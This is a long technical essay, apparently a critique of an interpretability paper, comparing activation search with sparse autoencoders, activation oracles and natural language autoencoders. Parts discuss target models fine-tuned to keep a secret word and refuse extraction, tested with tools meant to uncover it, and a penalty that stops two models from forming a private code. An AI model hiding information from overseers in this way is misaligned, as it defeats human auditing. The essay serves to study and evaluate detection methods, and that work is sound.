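Describing a trained tool as a database suggests a clear difference between storing records and learning from them, but the difference is often small. Take a linear probe d built as a difference of means between positive and negative records. Before any rescaling, its score for a new activation q is

q · d = (average of q · x over positives) − (average of q · x over negatives)

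So using the probe gives exactly the same result as comparing q with every record and averaging.

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved something similar for neural networks. Gradient descent, the standard way to train them, changes the weights in many small steps, each of which reduces the loss. If the steps are infinitely small, the trained network's output for a new input x is

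y(x) = b + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, b is the output before training, and aᵢ is the weight of each example. K measures similarity:

K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

The gradient ∇y(x) describes how the output for x would change if the weights changed slightly. K measures how similar two inputs are by adding up, over the course of training, how similarly the same changes to the weights would have affected their outputs. For a linear model, K is the inner product of the two inputs.

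On this account, an oracle is a pretrained language model plus a weighted lookup of its million training examples. This supports the database view less than it appears to, because the theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Domingos notes that b and the weights aᵢ depend on x, whereas an ordinary kernel machine, which predicts by comparing an input with stored examples, keeps them fixed. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret and argue that the proof instead shows that the network's rate of change at each moment is a kernel machine.

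Real training steps are not infinitely small, either. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) found in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* that the finite step size causes significant errors, and they derived an exact version for classifiers. That version requires the network to give the same output for every input before training. An oracle is far from meeting this condition, since it starts as a working language model.

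The similarity measure is a bigger problem for the database view. A search of stored activations uses a fixed measure, such as the inner product, while the trained tool's measure, K, depends on the network's design and on everything that happened during training. Even if a trained tool is a lookup, it may have learned during training which records are relevant, and a search by inner product would lack that information.

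Almost any network can be described as a lookup in some sense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team points out that, on a finite set of inputs, each neuron is equivalent to a table of its outputs, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. This is true whether the network has memorised its data or learned a general rule, so we can't use the description to distinguish the two, but we can do so by testing the network on new inputs.

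### Search and training in language models

Experiments with language models give a better idea of what storage and learning each contribute. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, took a model trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and stored its internal vector for every position in that same text, together with the word that came next. To predict a word in new text, their system finds the 1,024 nearest stored vectors and lets their next words vote, with closer ones counting for more. It then mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

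p = 0.25 × p(search) + 0.75 × p(model)

Letting a trained language model search its own training data reduced its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 18.65 to 16.12. Training was evidently lossy, in that the model had failed to use some of the information in that data. In another test, a model trained on 100 million tokens and allowed to search 3 billion reached 13.73, while one trained on all 3 billion reached 15.17.

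But the search worked well only because training had produced good vectors to compare. Matching short strings of words instead of vectors improved perplexity by just 0.2, compared with 1.9 for the vector search. The researchers also trained a network until it had memorised the whole text in its weights, but adding its predictions to the original model's improved perplexity by only 0.1.

Much of the benefit did not need a large store. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) replaced the store with a trained matrix that had one vector for each word in the vocabulary, about a five-thousandth as many entries, and kept more than half of the improvement. They also point out that a language model's ordinary output layer already works much like a search. It compares the current vector with one learned vector per word, while the search uses one stored vector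 per occurrence of the word.

Other researchers have deliberately trained networks to imitate a search. The network in *MLP Memory* (2025) takes a vector and directly predicts what the vote would have been. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a search of 207 billion tokens. The vectors for that search would take up about 1.7 petabytes uncompressed, at two bytes per number, while the paper's largest network takes up about 14 gigabytes. Even if that network is a lossy database, it is very useful, since adding it to a language model with 410 million parameters raised the average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.9 to 37.3, about the same as a model with 12 billion parameters.

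Imitating the search may not be the best use of training, though. *From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to bring a language model's predictions closer to those it makes after reading retrieved passages, without needing the passages. Compared with MLP Memory, the network corrected 11% more of the original model's errors and made 21% fewer of its correct answers wrong. The overall improvement was modest, but it came from learning how retrieved text changes the model's predictions, which a copy of the search does not learn.

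Search also has trouble when an answer has to be pieced together from more than one text. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) found that nearest-neighbour voting can help with tasks like judging a review's sentiment but generally hurts reasoning. When asked for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and guest-starred in *Twin Peaks*, the system retrieved only actors from *Stargate SG-1*. Even when the researchers always included the correct answer among the neighbours, accuracy on such questions was only 50%. This is a weakness of simple voting more than of HARP, because an agent that reads the retrieved texts could combine two of them.

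### What activations leave out about the model

A tool can generalise very well and still provide no privileged information. Millicent Li and colleagues' text-reconstruction model worked on texts outside its training data, but anyone with the input already had those texts. Conversely, HARP's single lookup for the secret words needed only ordinary records but often revealed something that was not in the prompt.

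A perfect description of a model's activations can still be misleading about the model. Activations are computed from the input, so they carry patterns in the data whether or not the model uses them. Suppose a model reads weather reports, and its activations represent the city and the temperature. Hot cities tend to be near the equator, so the activations form a cluster that an interpretability tool might label "tropical". If no later layer combines city and temperature, "tropical" would be a feature of the activations but not of the model.

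The sparsity penalty can make this worse. Suppose a model represents a letter's language and its formality as two directions at right angles, and later layers read them separately. If an SAE describes a formal French letter with both directions, each with a coefficient of 1, the penalty is 2. A single "formal French" direction needs a coefficient of only 1.41, so the penalty favors learning the combination. A search does little better, because the nearest records to a formal French letter are other formal French letters. An agent could separate the two concepts by choosing the right contrasts, but it couldn't learn from the records that the model represents them separately.

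More data would not solve this. Suppose we fine-tune one of two copies of a model, changing only the layers after layer 20. The copies may behave very differently, but their activations at layer 20 are identical for every input. An SAE trained on that layer, or a search of its stored activations, would give the same readings for both. By the data processing inequality, no algorithm that uses only these activations can tell the copies apart.

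An oracle is a partial exception. Its starting weights include a copy of the original model's later layers, but its training does not specifically reward it for working out what those layers do. With other tools, researchers have to study the later layers separately, either by examining their weights or by changing an activation and observing the output, as in HARP's steering experiment.

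## Whether the retrieval comparison was a fair one

The most direct test of the database view would search the same activations a trained tool learned from, along with their texts and any labels or answers. Balasubramanian and Feizi instead searched a sample of the Pile, while the SAE and the oracle learned from other text. The methods also received different activations and used different language models to read them. Some of these differences helped HARP, and others helped the methods it was compared with.

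### The records in the store

HARP is at a disadvantage against the SAE because the store is small. Balasubramanian and Feizi's low estimate is that the SAE learned from a billion activations, about 40 times as many as the store contains.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on roughly 10 million activations from three layers, fewer than HARP's store holds from one layer. But the store has none of the oracle's training questions and answers, and none of its chatbot conversations. Those conversations could help in finding the secret words, because the target models learned them through chat.

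The legal documents that Balasubramanian and Feizi added for the bills from Congress favoured HARP. Without them, no nearby record captured what a bill was about, but the paper doesn't report HARP's score in that case. The Wikipedia result, where HARP's margin was smaller, doesn't have this problem.

### Three experiments without a search

HARP did not search its store in concept detection, steering or the gender test, which together make up more than half of the evidence. The detection and gender directions come entirely from sentence pairs that the agent writes, and the agent's instructions for building them include no search tool.

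The store's average activation, x̄, does not affect the direction either. HARP subtracts it from every activation, but it cancels:

(mean of positives − x̄) − (mean of negatives − x̄) = mean of positives − mean of negatives

When HARP scores texts, subtracting x̄ shifts every score for a concept by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking or the AUC. In the gender test, x̄ cancels when HARP subtracts the original model's activations. Balasubramanian and Feizi would therefore have got the same results without the store.

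The same is almost certainly true of steering, because its directions must be the ones from the detection experiment. The paper prints three sets of instructions, for discovering concepts, naming secret words and detecting a given concept, but none for steering. Steering also used the same ten concepts as detection, and the paper describes it as steering with probes.

These experiments compare the trained tools with a probe built for the task from new examples. The probe often outperforms them, which is useful to know when choosing a method. But the new activations are not part of any tool's training data, so the result doesn't show what a search of that data could find. Only the concept discovery and secret word experiments show that.

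The gender test also gave HARP some unintended help. The instructions for building a probe use gender as their worked example and include a sample pair of sentences, so the agent started with an example answer for the concept it was tested on.

In the detection test, the clearest difference between HARP and the oracle depends on only 48 hard negatives for all ten concepts. The rest of the 768 examples are 360 positives and 360 random negatives. The two AUCs differ by 0.10, and a standard approximation puts the standard error of that difference at about 0.04, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain.

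### What the rivals had to work with

In concept discovery, every method received the average of a document's activations. This suits a search well because a stored record's inner product with the average equals the average of its inner products with the individual tokens' activations. HARP can therefore find records that match the document as a whole.

An SAE can lose information in the averaging because it sets low values to zero. Suppose that a "tariffs" feature has a value of 10 on one token in ten and −1 on the rest, before the SAE applies this cut-off. If the SAE encodes each token separately, the feature's average coefficient is 1. If it encodes the average activation instead, the value is

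(10 − 9)/10 = 0.1

Some SAEs, including Gemma Scope's, can set a value this small to zero, which removes the feature from the list. Encoding each token before averaging would have avoided this.

The oracle's training had not included averaged vectors. In the detection test, it again received one averaged vector per text, while HARP and the SAE could each use their highest-scoring token. Bauer and colleagues recommend giving an oracle at least 20 activations when comparing it with a model that reads the text. They also found that the frequency of its false claims fell roughly linearly as they supplied more activations.

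The choice of layer also handicapped the oracle. Balasubramanian and Feizi used a layer about three quarters of the way through the model because the SAE does well there. Karvonen and colleagues had found that their oracles did worse at that depth than at the halfway point on all three secret-keeping tests.

The SAE was at a different disadvantage because its reader saw only short automatic labels. Someone with an SAE can also look up the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and these are often more specific than the label. HARP's agent read text from the store, so some of its lead may come from reading passages instead of labels. Giving the SAE's reader the top texts for each feature would show how much.

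The detection test may also favour the SAE less than it appears to. If one of the SAE's labels is wrong, the test texts match the label rather than the feature, and the SAE loses points for the labeller's mistake. HARP's agent wrote its sentences from the same label, so it would still have been looking for the concept in the test texts.

Part of HARP's lead in concept discovery may also come from its loop of naming a concept, removing it and looking again. The oracle had to list five concepts at once. After the first concept on each list, 24% of its answers for BILLS and 31% for WIKI were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with under about 10% for HARP. An agent could also ask an oracle for one concept, project it out and ask again. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the lead comes from searching and how much from the loop.

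The agent's instructions for this task also list sample concepts, such as "Law and Crime", "Warfare" and "Castles", and call for answers at that level of generality. These look like the broad topics that human annotators use, so they probably raised HARP's score when the grader compared its list with people's notes. They may have lowered the score when the grader used the document itself and penalised generic answers.

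HARP used GPT-4o mini as its reader, the SAE used GPT-5 nano, and the oracle used a fine-tuned Gemma. It is harder to say which side gained from these choices. In the secret-word test, the methods also took activations from slightly different positions. HARP used the first token of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, while the other methods used the marker and the word "model" that follows it. The paper does not test the methods with the same reader or at the same position.

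### Why the same oracle scored 80% and 21%

The oracle that scored 80% in HARP's comparison had scored 21% when Karvonen and colleagues tested it on the same 20 secret-word models. The two teams used different activations, prompts and scoring rules, and some of these differences mattered more than others.

One cause is the choice of activations. When Karvonen and colleagues switched from the whole prompt to a single activation at the start of the assistant's turn, an oracle trained only on LatentQA improved from 4.4% to 21.6%. The whole prompt worked better on their other tests.

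The prompts probably mattered even more. Karvonen and colleagues used "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", while Balasubramanian and Feizi used requests such as "Nudge me in the right direction." A model has to use the secret word to prepare a hint, but it can refuse a demand without using it.

Bersia and Gaintseva compared both kinds of prompt on Qwen3-8B. Some of their target models had learned only to give hints about a secret word, and others had also learned to refuse attempts to extract it. The table shows how often a standard oracle, trained on the original Qwen, named the word. Each figure is an average over five words and two fine-tuning mixtures.

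| What the target model was asked for | Hinting models, exact word | Hinting models, exact or related | Refusing models, exact word | Refusing models, exact or related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hint | 93% | 95% | 36% | 41% |
| A hint, with a fixed neutral reply | 71% | 72% | 2% | 5% |
| The word itself | 58% | 64% | 0% | 1% |

Asking for a hint instead of the word raised the exact score by about 35 points for both kinds of model. Some of this gain may come from the text of the hint, because the activations came from the target model's reply. Forcing a reply such as "Okay, got it" (middle row) removes that help. The oracle still did better on the hinting models than it did with demands for the word, but it almost always failed on the refusing models.

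Counting related guesses added at most six points, so Balasubramanian and Feizi's scoring rule is unlikely to explain most of the gap, although they used a different judge that may have been more lenient. The layer they used cannot explain the gap either, because it should have lowered the oracle's score.

These effects come from different models and oracles, so they cannot simply be added up to 59 points, but the effects of the prompt and the choice of activation are easily large enough to account for most of the difference. This also means that HARP has been tested only on an easy version of the task, so nobody knows how well its search would do when a model is refusing a demand.

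The scoring rule accepted related words, which may still have affected the ranking. A search returns passages on a theme, so it could easily lead the agent to "music" when the secret is "song". An oracle's answer is more likely to be a specific word. If so, this rule helped HARP more than the oracle, but the paper doesn't give separate scores for exact guesses.

Accepting related words also makes lucky guesses more likely. The secrets include "song" and "dance", "ship" and "wave", and "snow" and "cloud", so one vague answer could count for several of them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks for this problem by counting how often the descriptions of each model mention the other models' secret words. For most models, their own word came up considerably more often than the others. Balasubramanian and Feizi could run a similar check on their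 existing guesses by scoring each one against the other 19 secrets.

### Is 80% really higher than 73%?

With 20 words and ten prompts for each, both methods had 200 attempts. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be

√(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.73 × 0.27/200) ≈ 0.042

or about 4 percentage points. The observed difference of 7 points is only 1.7 standard errors, and the 95% interval runs from HARP being 1 point ahead to the oracle being 15 points ahead.

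The attempts are not independent, though. The ten prompts for a word all go to the same fine-tuned model, and they are little more than paraphrases of "Hint me". A method that fails on one of them will often fail on the rest. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same word, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1)ρ

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 5.5, and the standard error rises to about 10 points. The interval then runs from a 12-point lead for HARP to a 26-point lead for the oracle.

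The true uncertainty may be smaller than this because both methods were tested on the same words. If the same words tend to be hard for both, much of the variation cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The right calculation would measure how much the difference in scores varies across the 20 words. The paper plots the scores for each word but does not report this calculation.

Balasubramanian and Feizi's reason for leaving out error bars therefore does not hold for this result. The experiment doesn't show that the oracle is better than a search, or that the two are about equally good, since a difference of 15 points would also fit the data. HARP's 22-point lead over the SAE is better supported, at nearly five standard errors if the attempts are independent and about two if their correlation is 0.5.

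The paper also ran the secret-word and gender tests with both raw activations and differences from the original model, then reported the best numbers. According to the paper, the two versions gave similar results, though HARP and the SAE did slightly better with differences. Choosing the better version after seeing the scores usually makes a method look slightly better than it is, which matters here because the gaps between HARP and the oracle are small.

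### Lower bounds on both sides

The best defence of HARP is that it did this well with a small store of ordinary documents. If searching a few thousand documents is enough to identify most of the secrets, searching the SAE's far larger training set should work at least as well. This assumes that the larger set covers the same subjects and that the extra records do not displace useful results. Both assumptions are plausible, although a larger store could fill the top ten results with near-copies of one document.

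HARP's agent seems to have had more tuning than its store. The agent's instructions warn about near-copies, with the example of a set of results about textile mills in Llanelli, Wales. Such a specific warning probably came from watching the agent mishandle near-copies.

Balasubramanian and Feizi are right to call their results a lower bound on how well search can do, but the trained tools' scores are lower bounds too. The SAE might do better if its reader saw passages instead of labels, and the oracle might do better with more activations or an earlier layer. We therefore cannot tell from these scores which method would win if each were used well.

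HARP's 73% shows that naming a secret word under these conditions is not enough to distinguish a trained tool from a search, unless much of that score comes from vague guesses that happen to fit. Both experiments that used the store also provide fairly strong evidence against the SAE, at least when, as is common, a language model is given the labels of the most active features.

Whether the oracle reveals more than a search of its own training data is still an open question. Answering it would require searching the oracle's training examples, including the questions and answers. The store needed for that search would probably be smaller than the one HARP already has.

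## Whether learned dictionaries add anything to the data they summarise

SAEs are the simplest case for the database view because, unlike oracles, they start with no prior knowledge. Everything an SAE's dictionary contains about the target model comes from the activations it was trained on.

One way to measure what training adds to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is to leave part of it untrained. If the SAE works almost as well with random directions as with learned ones, the learned directions can't be adding much.

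### Random parts in place of learned ones

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three such baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In the frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions are random and fixed, but training adjusts the encoder, which sets how much of each direction to use. In the frozen encoder, each feature responds to a fixed random pattern in the activations, and training sets only the threshold at which the feature becomes active and the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation. The soft-frozen decoder lets training change the directions but keeps each one at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, moving it back whenever a training step takes it further away.

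The researchers trained ordinary SAEs and all three baselines on 500 million tokens, using activations from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and dictionaries of 73,728 features. They then compared them on four standard measures:

- Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt copies reproduce.
- For interpretability, a language model describes a feature from passages that activate it strongly. Another model then uses the description to tell 50 activating passages from 50 others.
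- Sparse probing picks the feature whose activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as a news topic, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect the concept from that feature alone. A second version uses five features.
- Causal editing replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speaking French.

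The paper reports that baselines nearly matched trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline produced all three scores; the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the other two from the soft-frozen decoder. These are the fuller results for BatchTopK, a current type of SAE that keeps only the largest coefficients in each batch of activations.

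| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across two models and three layers, fully trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scored higher than the frozen versions in almost every comparison. The difference was statistically significant in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

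Each editing score is the average of how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would fail at the first and succeed at the second, so it would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than no edit, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is a real effect. At the other two layers tested, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so the tie there is uninformative.

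That leaves the soft-frozen decoder as the serious rival. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a vanishingly small chance that any of its directions could line up exactly with a given concept, and they conclude that it scores well without learning meaningful directions. But a direction doesn't have to line up exactly to be useful. If r is the random starting point and f is a concept at right angles to it, the rule allows

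d = 0.8r + 0.6f

This direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.09. A soft-frozen dictionary can therefore learn a great deal. With the limit raised to 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with such a concept, editing still scored 0.68 and one-feature probing 0.64. Directions that roughly match a concept are therefore enough for these tests, but the results do not show that random directions would be.

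The frozen decoder probably scores well on probing because it has tens of thousands of random directions. A few will respond to almost any concept by chance, and the test selects the best of them. The encoder was also trained, and the version that scored 0.69 used random directions drawn to match the overall spread of real activations. With directions drawn evenly from all possible ones, the score was 0.67.

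The paper presents its results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs themselves, which seems right. Training clearly improves the dictionary, but a good score on these measures doesn't show whether the dictionary contains the concepts the model represents.

### Recovering known concepts

Researchers can check this directly with artificial data because they know which directions it was built from. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to make each artificial activation. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features, then counted how many of the true directions each SAE had matched with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

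When all 3,200 directions were equally common, BatchTopK found 3 of them, although its explained variance was about 0.67. Two other types did about as badly, but TopK, which allows exactly 20 features per activation, found 99.9% of the directions.

In a more realistic version, the most common directions appeared in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four types of dictionary explained 71% of the variance, but nearly all the directions they recovered were common ones. Three of the types recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and TopK recovered 43%.

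This is a hard test. A standard rough estimate of how many numbers an activation needs, if a method is to recover k active concepts out of N, is

k ln(N/k) = 20 × ln(160) ≈ 101

The artificial activations had 100 numbers each, which put them near the limit of what any method could manage. Real activations have more numbers. TopK's near-perfect score shows that the easier version was solvable. However, TopK had no such advantage over its frozen versions on real activations, so its success may depend on the artificial set-up.

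The bias towards common concepts should carry over to real models, because it follows from the training loss. If two concepts are equally strong when present, leaving out one that appears in 1 in 16 activations adds about 20,000 times as much to the average loss as leaving out one that appears in 1 in 316,000. A dictionary with limited room will therefore drop the rare one.

A store of activations drops nothing, so at that frequency HARP's 26 million records would include about 80 with the rare concept. A search might miss them if the concept is only a small part of each activation, but the information would still be there. This is the best argument for the "lossy database" description.

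An SAE can miss a concept that matters a great deal to its user if that concept is rare in the training text. In a 2024 case study of the direction behind a model's refusals, Kissane and colleagues reported that SAEs depend heavily on their training dataset. Balasubramanian and Feizi cite this work as a sign that SAEs may not generalise beyond their data.

Lamsiyah and colleagues report that Muhamed and colleagues (2025) improved coverage of rare concepts by choosing specialised training text and changing the loss to emphasise those concepts. A newer method, Group Bias Adaptation, gives each group of features a different target frequency. In a synthetic test with 128 concepts, it recovered all of them when its groups covered the right frequencies, but only 3.9% when they did not. In the same work, TopK's recovery also fell, from 98.4% to 23.4%, when it used 50 features per activation instead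 of 20. Nobody knows the correct settings for a real language model, so these successes are hard to transfer to one.

### High scores from untrained models

Another check is to randomise the language model rather than the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on the activations of the real and randomised models, then had a language model write and test descriptions of 100 features from each SAE.

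In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the real ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the largest. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, so its interpretable features must come from the text. Each occurrence of a word starts from the same vector, and random layers preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to find a feature for the word. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a different random vector, scores fell to about chance.

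The features did differ in kind. In the real models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented something more abstract. In the random models, they kept responding to only one or a few words.

A feature that responds to the word "tariff" can be described perfectly from the input text and still reveal nothing that the model learned. Interpretability scores may also disagree with each other. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), a study of SAEs for image models, found that the standard measures of interpretability correlated neither with one another nor with an automatic score checked against human judgements.

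### When the concept has a name

Practical tasks avoid some of these difficulties, since a method either detects a concept or doesn't. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote the training examples, 72 with each concept and 72 without, for less than one cent per concept.

Methods that read activations, including the difference of means, did best at detecting concepts. Prompting did best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from the labels of their own features. The SAEs did contribute to the other methods' success, because those labels supplied the list of concepts to look for. A language model could also write such a list, but its list might not include the same concepts.

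Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected the automatic labels were at fault, so they replaced them with tags, such as "baseball", that Stack Exchange users had given their own posts. They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each common tag. After removing features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, they kept the 50 best matches for each forum and tuned the steering strength for each match.

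In several tests, these features steered Gemma about as well as AxBench's fine-tuning baseline, though less well overall than prompting. Randomly chosen features with their old labels did as badly as before. The dictionary evidently contains some good steering directions that its labels don't describe.

The comparison with fine-tuning is generous to the features, however, because fine-tuning was scored on AxBench's concepts, not on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also improved with the tags, perhaps because they are simpler, so fine-tuning might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also needed labelled posts to find their features. Anyone with those posts could compute a difference of means, and the paper does not test whether the selected features steer better than that.

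The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues reports that some early classification results also favoured SAE features, in this case over classifiers that used the activation at the last token. Much of this apparent advantage disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in work on sparse probing, added baselines that learn which tokens in the original activations to attend to. The survey also reports a 2026 test of steering a model to answer in a chosen language, in which a difference of means scored 84.5 on the original activations and 42.3 on SAE features. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

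SAEs unsurprisingly lose these comparisons, because a probe is trained on the concept in question, whereas an SAE can offer only the closest feature in a dictionary learned before that concept was chosen. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. They find SAEs more compelling when people want a reusable set of fine-grained features for discovery or for comparing texts on many questions at once.

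### When nobody knows what to look for

The best evidence for SAEs as tools of discovery comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by Jiang, Sun and colleagues. They ran documents through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 features, and recorded the highest value each feature reached in each document. This turns any document, whoever wrote it, into a list of the concepts it contains, which makes documents easy to compare.

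To find differences between two collections of documents, the researchers counted how many documents in each collection activated each SAE feature and looked at the largest gaps. One language model then summarised the results and another checked them. Among replies to 1,000 chat prompts, this method found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. The rival methods, which had a language model read the replies and propose differences directly, found smaller differences on average. In this comparison, they used 25 to 28 million tokens, while the SAE method used 3.5 million.

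Counting can also reveal concepts that occur together. The researchers hid ten texts with an odd combination, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary documents. Searching for pairs of features that often appeared together but had unrelated labels recovered the hidden combinations. A language model that read all the documents found some of these combinations in some runs but missed them in others, depending on the order of the texts.

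The method then found a correlation that nobody had planted. In a sample of 10,000 examples used to fine-tune the model Tulu 3, features for mathematics and lists in the prompts correlated with a feature for "hope" in the answers. Many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu had learned to use the phrase, even on programming problems, mostly when they had several parts and mentioned a character. A language model asked to find correlations in the same data did not find this one.

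In property-based retrieval, a user describes a quality such as tone or style, and the system ranks texts by the features whose labels match that description. Across six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries per collection, SAEs generally matched or beat ordinary text embeddings. For a query describing a model stuck in a repetitive loop, an ordinary embedding returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned a text that repeated the same few French words. Combining the SAE's rankings with those of the best rival method worked better than using either alone.

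The SAE did best on chat replies, reasoning traces and the Pile, the collections most like the chatbot conversations it was trained on. Kissane and colleagues described this dataset dependence, and here it limits the SAE's use for exploring data.

Movva and colleagues (2025) had earlier used SAEs to generate hypotheses. They trained an SAE on embeddings of the documents under study, then fitted a regression to find which features predicted a label of interest. Their approach still needs labels, but researchers don't have to guess in advance which properties of the text will matter.

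These results fit the proposed division, in which dictionaries help with discovery but do worse than other methods when the concept already has a name. Property-based retrieval fits less neatly because the user names the property, but there the SAE was compared with text embeddings and keyword search, not probes. When a user has a name for a concept but no examples, a labelled dictionary is a convenient index. But if a language model can write 144 examples for less than a cent, a probe trained on them might well do better.

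### Discovery in one passage and across thousands

HARP clearly beat the SAE at concept discovery, where nobody named the concepts in advance, even though a simple reading of the division would lead us to expect the SAE to win.

One explanation is that the two tasks differ. Balasubramanian and Feizi asked for five concepts in a single averaged activation, while Jiang and colleagues looked for patterns across thousands of documents. A fixed dictionary has a clear advantage in the second task. Feature 30,037, for example, is the same feature in every document, so a program can count it. With 65,536 features there are about 2.1 billion pairs, and a computer can check all of them with simple arithmetic.

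HARP writes a new list of concepts for every activation. It might report "Fisheries" for one bill and "Fishing" for another, and somebody would have to decide whether these are the same concept before counting them. The Grok-4 comparison involved about 10,000 replies, so at up to 25 rounds each, HARP could need 250,000 language model calls just to produce the lists. Retrieving similar texts tells us more about a single passage than a feature's short label does, but the label's consistency matters more than its detail when comparing many passages.

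The choice of SAE may also have mattered. The bills and Wikipedia articles in HARP's test came from experiments in which Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on each collection, whereas Balasubramanian and Feizi used a general-purpose one. Their choice was reasonable, since people usually apply SAEs to a model this way, but it means the result partly reflects the choice of training data. An SAE trained on legal text, like the documents they added to HARP's store, might have closed some of the gap on the bills.

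So the division holds in a narrower form, in which a learned dictionary is useful for counting many unnamed concepts across many texts. This is an advantage in organisation and cost, and it doesn't show that the dictionary contains anything the stored activations lack. Jiang and colleagues compared their SAE with language models and text embeddings, but not with any method that used the same Llama activations without the dictionary, so some of the SAE's success may come from Llama.

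A fixed vocabulary doesn't have to be learned. ITDA's dictionary of stored activations would also give every entry a permanent number, and so would a dictionary of random directions. If either could find the Croatian emojis and the hopeful maths answers, the benefit would come from having a fixed list, and the learned directions would add little. This is possible given the random dictionary's probing score, but its poor reconstruction suggests that it would miss a lot.

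The exploratory results also concern texts more than models. Llama only processes the texts, and the findings are about what other models or people wrote. Even the discovery about Tulu 3 began when researchers ran its training data through another model. They confirmed it by giving Tulu new prompts and didn't need to examine Tulu's activations.

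## Which kinds of training could get past search

Most trained tools so far learn from texts, answers and labels. A search can store all of these too, so it isn't surprising that it often does nearly as well.

Some newer methods use different training targets. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) learn to describe an activation well enough for a second model to rebuild it. Other models learn to predict the result of an experiment on the target model, such as replacing one of its activations or editing its prompt. No stored text contains such a result until somebody runs the experiment. Under the working definition, though, the search used for comparison should also have access to those results, so an unusual training target doesn't guarantee that a tool will reveal more than the search.

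### Rebuilding an activation from words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA) built from two copies of the target model. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which an activation replaces one token's vector, and writes a few short passages about the activation. The second copy, the reconstructor, is cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It receives only the verbalizer's passages, and a learned linear map turns its final vector into the rebuilt activation.

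If h is the activation, z the text and R(z) the rebuilt activation, training tries to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance from the activations is 0.5 to h̄ and 0.15 to their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

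Unmodified copies of the target model write nonsense at first, because they have never been given an activation in place of a word. So the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text, then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

After that, training no longer needs the summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write descriptions that the reconstructor can use. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its earlier style to prevent the two models from developing a private code. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

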